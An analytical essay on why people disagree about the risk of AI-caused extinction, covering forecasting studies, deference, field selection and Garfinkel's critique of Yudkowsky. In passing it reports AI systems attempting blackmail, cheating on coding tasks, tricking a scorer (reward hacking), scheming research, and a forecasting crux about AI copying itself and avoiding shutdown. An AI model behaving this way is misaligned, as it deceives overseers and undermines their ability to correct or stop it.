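A belief based on evidence should weaken when the evidence turns against it. Barnett and colleagues say that no evidence could weaken the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the answer, since they co-founded an AI company, Mechanize, and begin their essay by saying that critics accuse their work of threatening the world.

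Barnett and colleagues' main example is how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly chatbots. The book's online supplement says that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might likewise be plotting to poison everybody, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards said that their theory had allowed for it.

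The comparison with cookies is too generous to the chatbot. A job interview might be a closer comparison. Nearly everyone is pleasant in an interview because they want the job, so the employer learns little from it. The employer would learn much more from months of good behaviour when nobody is checking. Likewise, how an AI behaves in situations its developers didn't train it for, or when it seems unaware of a test, is better evidence about its motives than its politeness in chat.

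The supplement describes a model that tried blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and treats these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all too human. One reader of their essay thought this was beside the point, because a human who became superintelligent could also be extremely dangerous.

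Another commenter defended reasoning from theory, arguing that if a person can already think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a sufficiently capable AI could presumably think of it too, even if present models can't. The commenter also complained that when researchers produce deceptive behaviour in an experiment, sceptics dismiss the set-up as artificial. Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that a danger is possible, and supporting MIRI's 90 per cent estimate requires evidence that the danger is likely.

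The charge of unfalsifiability also conflicts with another part of the essay. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory "would most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill people, and that users rarely if ever catch them doing so. If that counts against the theory, the theory can be tested against evidence. A fairer complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't said clearly enough, in advance, what would change their minds.

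Experiments could settle some of the dispute. Barnett and colleagues think training an AI is more like learning in a human brain than like natural selection, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison. Evolution can change behaviour only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network, so training should produce more predictable results. They point out that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too. Researchers can test how predictable training is by trying to give a model a particular goal and watching how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

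Evidence that favors one side over the other can be hard to find. Both sides can say they expected something like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares can call the agents' attempt to trick their scorer an example of AI pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The 2025 essay had already listed reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, among the most plausible future risks, because existing systems did it.

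People who worry about AI do change their estimates. Carlsmith and Greenblatt have both become more concerned, while 69 per cent of the safety researchers in the 2020 survey had lowered their estimate for the classic superintelligence scenario.

### When concerned and sceptical forecasters talked

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions on which the two sides would make different predictions. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical discussed the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The concerned participants were all specialists in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

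Neither group moved much towards the other. By the end, the median estimate was 20 per cent among the concerned and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics, so at least one group must have been badly wrong.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about 1 percentage point on average. So even if the groups agreed about what happened in the next few years, they would probably still disagree about extinction.

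The sceptics and the concerned agreed more about the long term. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent, and the concerned 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster could come and whether it would be as bad as extinction or permanent collapse.

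The researchers thought the gap had more to do with different long-term expectations and worldviews than with a failure to engage with the other side's arguments, since the participants had spent weeks on those arguments. The sceptics tended to expect slower change, thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and wanted strong evidence before accepting such an unusual claim. The concerned participants put more weight on the dangers of creating agents more capable than people.

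This is a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence of how far most people would change their views. It also can't show whether bias was responsible. The concerned participants might have been captivated by stories of takeover, or the sceptics might have been unable to take seriously something that had never happened.

An experiment could test whether stories affect AI researchers' estimates. Half of the researchers would read a detailed account of extinction before estimating its probability, and half would see only the question. If the first half gave higher estimates, the story probably had an effect, but the result wouldn't show which half was closer to the truth. Redelmeier and colleagues could tell that the doctors in their study guessed too high because hospitals had recorded what happened to earlier patients, and there are no such records for extinction.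 Known biases could have led someone to 20 per cent, or to 0.12 per cent, by mistake, but to show that this happened, a critic has to find the mistake in that person's reasons.

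## How conviction and influential people steer attention

Few people can check every argument about AI and extinction, so most rely partly on deference, which means adopting a belief because someone they trust holds it. Deference saves a lot of time, and it also lets one person's mistake or insight become the starting assumption of people who have never examined it.

### From one person's certainty to a shared agenda

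New fields tend to begin with people who are unusually sure that the subject matters. About 25 years ago, Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers say his writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field. Someone who thought an AI catastrophe was only possible would have been less likely to devote a career to it when hardly anyone else took it seriously. So the founder of such a field will probably be more worried than most informed people, whether or not the worry is justified.

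People who find the argument for catastrophic AI risk convincing are more likely to join the field later than others who have heard it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 students hear the argument. A hundred find it convincing and put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent, while the other 900 put it at 1 per cent, so the average is about 4 per cent. If half of the convinced students and one in a hundred of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 59 people whose average estimate is about 26 per cent. A survey of the field would find far more concern than a survey of the students, even though nobody had changed their mind.

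Organisations select people too. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows. People who want to join the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss their work, have to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. These are sensible ways to save time and keep standards up, but they probably make it harder for people who disagree with those already inside to get in.

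Newcomers have to learn what the field thinks, but much of that isn't in print. McLean began his interviews with safety experts because many of their ideas existed only in their heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices. If nobody has written an argument down, a newcomer can't look up the objections to it and may learn only that respected colleagues accept it.

Repetition can then look like independent agreement. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that AI is a serious danger, and that an expert who examines the question is three times as likely to become alarmed if the danger is real as if it isn't. One alarmed expert should raise your odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. Three who examined it independently should raise them to 27 to 9, or 75 per cent. But if the second and third just trusted the first, their alarm adds no evidence and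 you should stay at 25 per cent.

Transformer quotes a paper that raises a similar concern about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. According to the paper, a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and they belong to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. Other researchers can at least repeat those experiments, but they can't check an estimate of the probability of extinction that way, so it is harder to tell whether people who give similar estimates have separate reasons or all rely on the same ones.

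Finally, funding can turn a shared belief into jobs. Since January 2024, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. A few donors connected with effective altruism also fund many of the programmes that train new researchers, who then write the papers that later newcomers read. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers for what he considers a misguided surge of work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. This is one critic's opinion, and the surge has no special connection with extinction, but it shows how funders might steer a field.

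All of this could happen without bad faith, even in a field whose founder was right. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so it funds some criticism of the community it supports.

### Garfinkel's case against special deference

In 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay suggesting that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, responded later that year with "On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates". He argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to any other smart person who has thought about it for a long time. He noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and has spent years setting out his arguments so that people can judge them.

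Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still considered extremely high. He argued against special deference mainly by citing five examples of what he considered dramatic overconfidence.

| When | What Yudkowsky believed | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, aged about 20 | Powerful nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause extinction by default | It didn't arrive |
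| 2001 | His small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It didn't |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power could write an AI that rewrote itself and took over the world | Progress has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data |
| Early 2010s | The chance of doom was around 50 per cent | The arguments had large gaps and relied on a sudden leap in AI ability |
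| Mid-2010s | Theorems about rational choice supported the case for AI risk | Later critics found that the theorems imply little or nothing about how AI will behave |

Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky has never seemed to take this record into account. Yudkowsky has written about his early mistakes, but mostly to explain why he took so long to worry about misaligned AI.

The first example is the closest to his present view, since it also involved near-certain doom from a new technology. Garfinkel understands that this belief was a large part of the reason for founding the institute, which at first tried to build superintelligence quickly to protect people from nanotechnology. The last two examples are weaker because they depend on accepting other people's criticisms of the arguments.

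The third looks slightly better for Yudkowsky than it did in 2022. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, AI became much better at speeding up AI research in the year to September 2026, which brings one part of his 2008 forecast closer to coming true. But these systems run in huge data centres, as Garfinkel would have expected. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, was right to emphasise computing power and data, though he also praised an approach to AI that Garfinkel says now looks like a dead end.

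Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples, and that a full review of Yudkowsky's predictions would reflect better on him. He hadn't fully read some of the works he described, and thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that he would want to correct something. A list like this can show that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong about important things, but not whether he is wrong more often than other people who make bold predictions, since Garfinkel didn't compare him with any.

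He thought excessive estimates of doom could lead to "underprioritizing other risks, including other potential existential risks from AI", make people anxious, and make the community look like a cult. He particularly feared "deference cascades", in which people trust others who are themselves trusting someone else. New members seemed most at risk because they might not know how much experts disagreed.

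### What his critics answered

Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight but strongly disliked the method. He argued that people without embarrassing predictions have mostly avoided making large claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his general outlook a lot of weight, because coherent outlooks are rare. Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually reliable probabilities.

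Ngo also thought it counted in Yudkowsky's favor that effective altruists had come much closer to his views over the previous decade. This shift is good evidence only if they had independent reasons for it. If many of them changed their views because they trusted him, the shift is an example of what Garfinkel was complaining about.

Ngo and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, then argued about whether the exact probabilities matter. Ngo's example concerned a research programme that is valuable only if certain claims are true. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims a 90 per cent chance and everyone else gives them 10 per cent. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, and gives it 30 per cent of the total weight, arrives at:

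(0.3 × 0.45) + (0.7 × 0.10) ≈ 0.21

This is about twice what the funder would have estimated without giving him special weight. Ngo thinks a factor of two rarely changes a grant decision, because so much else is uncertain.

Shah replied with an example in which the factor is far larger. If AI is 99.99 per cent likely to kill everyone, which was his guess at Yudkowsky's view, work to stop a pandemic from causing extinction matters in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 per cent, as Shah believed, the work matters in more than half of cases, which makes it at least 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo objected that someone who accepts Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should also accept his view that money can do little about it, which makes AI a less attractive alternative.

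Both points are sound, but Shah's matters more to a community deciding what to neglect. In the earlier logarithmic model, a high enough probability for one scenario justified giving it nearly all the effort. People who defer to Yudkowsky's ideas about what to study can still use their own probabilities when they divide money and labour.

In later comments under the post, Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't supported its central claim well enough. He had shown weaknesses in Yudkowsky's record without properly weighing them against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. While reading old papers and mailing lists, he had got the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He then picked the first examples that came to mind, and dropped this broader claim when he realised he might not be able to defend it. He thought he might also remove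 the example about rational choice.

He stood by the rest, including the nanotechnology example, which some readers had compared to a silly school essay. He pointed out that few people that age start an organisation to stop a technology from killing everyone. He also thought the response to "Death with Dignity" was evidence of deference, since the essay caused a stir without making any important new arguments. The response is evidence that people cared what Yudkowsky believed, but some of them may have been upset by the essay or argued with it without adopting his estimate.

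### What familiarity does to concern

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Soares, examines persuasion more directly. It reports how an event with Soares affected the audience's views. In March 2026, he spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Kestin, who teaches physics there and put counterarguments to him. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

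They asked their version of the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment before and after the event, and told people to assume that nobody did much to hinder AI companies. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. The mean, calculated from band midpoints, rose by about 6 points to 56.9 per cent. Most people gave the same answer twice, but 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one.

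| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The table leaves out one person who knew nothing about the subject beforehand. Two of the ten experts moved down, which is too few to mean much.

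In just an hour, the newcomers also became more confident about humanity's fate, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Good arguments should change newcomers' minds more than experts', because newcomers haven't heard them before. But newcomers would also change their minds more if a confident speaker had impressed them, so the results fit both explanations.

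Soares was the speaker and a co-author of both the study and the book, so he had an interest in the outcome. Some people may have felt they should report more concern after an hour with him, although their answers were anonymous. The audience had also chosen to come and was already worried. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. As with other joint questions, the answers don't separate fear of dying from fear of losing control.

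Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas in AI safety. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The ideas included instrumental convergence, which is behind MIRI's claim that power and resources are useful for almost any goal. Only 21 per cent of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks.

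Some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, as Field suggests, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who join the community pick up its vocabulary and concerns together. One of the four safety ideas on Field's list, "coherent extrapolated volition", comes from a 2004 paper by Yudkowsky, so knowing it is partly a sign of having read him.

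The make-up of the sample adds to the difficulty, because about ten respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme. They knew the safety terms best and were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated, so they could account for much of the weak correlation. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could therefore argue that worry comes from ignorance of how AI works, and the evidence for that is about as good as the evidence that scepticism comes from ignorance of AI safety.

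An experiment could separate these explanations, and Field included a small one. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not clearly enough to attribute the rise to the readings. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. A better test would give people with little knowledge of AI safety a proper course that includes the best replies to each argument, then ask for their views again a year later.

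### When one person's conviction makes news

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought a years-old debate among researchers to a far larger audience. Axios reports that his post received more than 110 million views, and that it became much more explosive when Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Most readers were surprised that someone responsible for making AI safe held Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, though it wasn't unusual among people who worry about AI.

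The two warnings carry some weight because Coxon and Hubinger may have acted against their own interests by giving them. Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger contradicted companies' usual reassurances about their products, though some people suspected a marketing exercise before Anthropic's expected sale of shares. Willingness to act against one's own interests is good evidence of sincerity. But a sincere person can still be wrong, and two colleagues who have read the same arguments and worked at the same company aren't independent witnesses.

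Axios listed several well-known people to show that others agreed with Hubinger. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure could include many outcomes that people survive, so it doesn't directly support Hubinger's.

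Different audiences can also understand the same number differently. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People elsewhere compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug, and are understandably appalled. By the time Axios published its report, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was convening senators for a briefing. Coxon's post may not have prompted his concern, but it made the public far more attentive to him.

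### Influence away from extinction

The same social forces can make extinction seem less important. Hutchinson lists several that may have shifted longtermists' attention towards power concentration without giving them a good reason to believe the change was right.

The upheaval on OpenAI's board made power concentration frightening in a way that theory hadn't. OpenAI and DeepMind had once talked a great deal about keeping the world safe, and now people saw powerful figures apparently competing for control. Hutchinson points out that seeing this could change people's feelings even if the behaviour was no worse than they should already have expected. Growing division in American politics may have had a similar effect by making the defence of democracy feel urgent.

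As more people outside the longtermist community have begun to work on AI, longtermists have also gained a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to emphasise the dangers that these allies find plausible. Hutchinson admits that she has been influenced too. She now gives somewhat more priority to risks that wouldn't kill everyone, and worries that she is partly deferring to the general mood without fully understanding the reasons for it.

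Tobias Häberli, another participant in the discussion, agreed that the focus had moved away from extinction over the previous two years, but he remembered more talk of positive visions for the future a decade ago than two or three years ago. If he is right, the intense focus on extinction may have been a temporary fashion that peaked around 2023 and 2024, soon after the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Hutchinson hadn't noticed the trend Häberli described. Charlie Guthmann thought the community had fallen too easily for arguments about astronomical numbers of future lives.

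Millwood offered a more innocent explanation for the shift. He started with a simple story in which a superintelligence kills everyone, and came to worry about other dangers as he studied the details. He had assumed that the community did the same, though he conceded that the other dangers might have been new only to him. If he was right about the community, better understanding caused at least part of the shift.

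A dispute about the 2026 Summit on Existential Security raised the possibility that its organisers had helped to produce the consensus they reported. In their survey, most respondents wanted more work on preventing people from seizing power with AI. A critic described the process like this:

1. Invite people partly because they share a certain outlook.
2. Ask them to read memos by some of the most central people who hold it.
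3. Survey them.
4. Present the results as agreement among leaders and key thinkers in the field.

The critic, whom others in the discussion called Jan, is probably Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. He guessed that the invitees represented only about 30 per cent of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and called the result an echo chamber.

Ollie Rodriguez, replying for the organisers, accepted that the summit had selected people with a similar outlook, that widely read memos had emphasised AI-enabled takeovers by humans, and that some people had read them before answering. But he thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. The organisers had recommended particular memos only at the start and soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, which favoured those about power concentration. He also thought many people had probably answered before reading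 any, though he didn't have full data.

The votes are a weak defence, because they came from the people whose selection was in dispute. It is more useful to know whether people answered before or after reading the memos. If those who answered before were just as keen on work against human takeover, the memos probably didn't cause that enthusiasm. That comparison still wouldn't cover people who were never invited.

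Ngo thought Rodriguez had missed the point, since several groups that care about existential risk have quite different outlooks. He named MIRI, the campaigners who want to pause AI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how multiple AI systems interact with society, and Anthropic. One attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five had decent representation at the summit. Ngo suggested asking whether the organisers had invited the biggest critics of the consensus from each group, and expected the summit to get a middling score.

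He has also argued that Anthropic is now, implicitly, the cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism. If so, a company that builds AI has a great deal of influence over what the movement worries about, though it isn't clear in which direction. Anthropic's critics could cite Ngo's claim as a reason to suspect the movement of going easy on the company, yet Hubinger's warning about extinction came from inside the company.

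### When deference is reasonable

How someone came to believe a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. A researcher who first worried about AI because of a Harry Potter story might be right about the danger, even if another came to dismiss it after years in a laboratory. We therefore can't refute the extinction view by tracing it to Yudkowsky's influence, or dismiss the interest in power concentration by tracing it to American politics.

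The origin of a belief affects how much the belief itself should count as evidence. If someone would have come to fear extinction whether or not the danger was real, perhaps because all their friends did, their fear isn't evidence about the danger either way. We still have to judge any argument they give on its merits.

Deference makes most sense when the person deferring has little time or knowledge, the expert has been right about similar questions, and other experts reached the same view independently. Weather forecasters meet these conditions well because they find out every day whether they were right, but nobody has that kind of record on extinction. Safety researchers therefore deserve more trust about what current systems can do, which they test, than about the probability that a future one will kill everyone. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence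 also deserves more trust than his 10 per cent estimate, because he is well placed to know the company's plans.

Being the first to think of an idea gives others only limited reason to trust a person's judgment about it. Pioneers have usually spent longer on the subject than anyone else, but Garfinkel notes that they may be attached to their theory, or may have got there early because they are quick to feel certain. Someone who began as a sceptic and was later persuaded has at least shown that they can change their mind. Garfinkel also distinguishes influence from reliability by imagining that Yudkowsky never published anything and that a freak magnetic storm put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his judgment would be just as good.

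As a rough alternative, Garfinkel suggests giving a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He admits that this group may be biased towards high estimates because worried people are more likely to study the subject. Consulting well-informed people who looked into the danger and decided to work on something else would help correct for this bias.

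People can also make their estimates more useful to others by giving two numbers. Ngo distinguishes the credence someone reaches by their own reasoning from the one they hold after taking other people's views into account. Someone might put extinction at 3 per cent on the arguments alone and at 10 per cent after deferring to colleagues. The 10 per cent is the better guide for their own decisions, but anyone combining expert opinions should count only the 3 per cent as a separate opinion.
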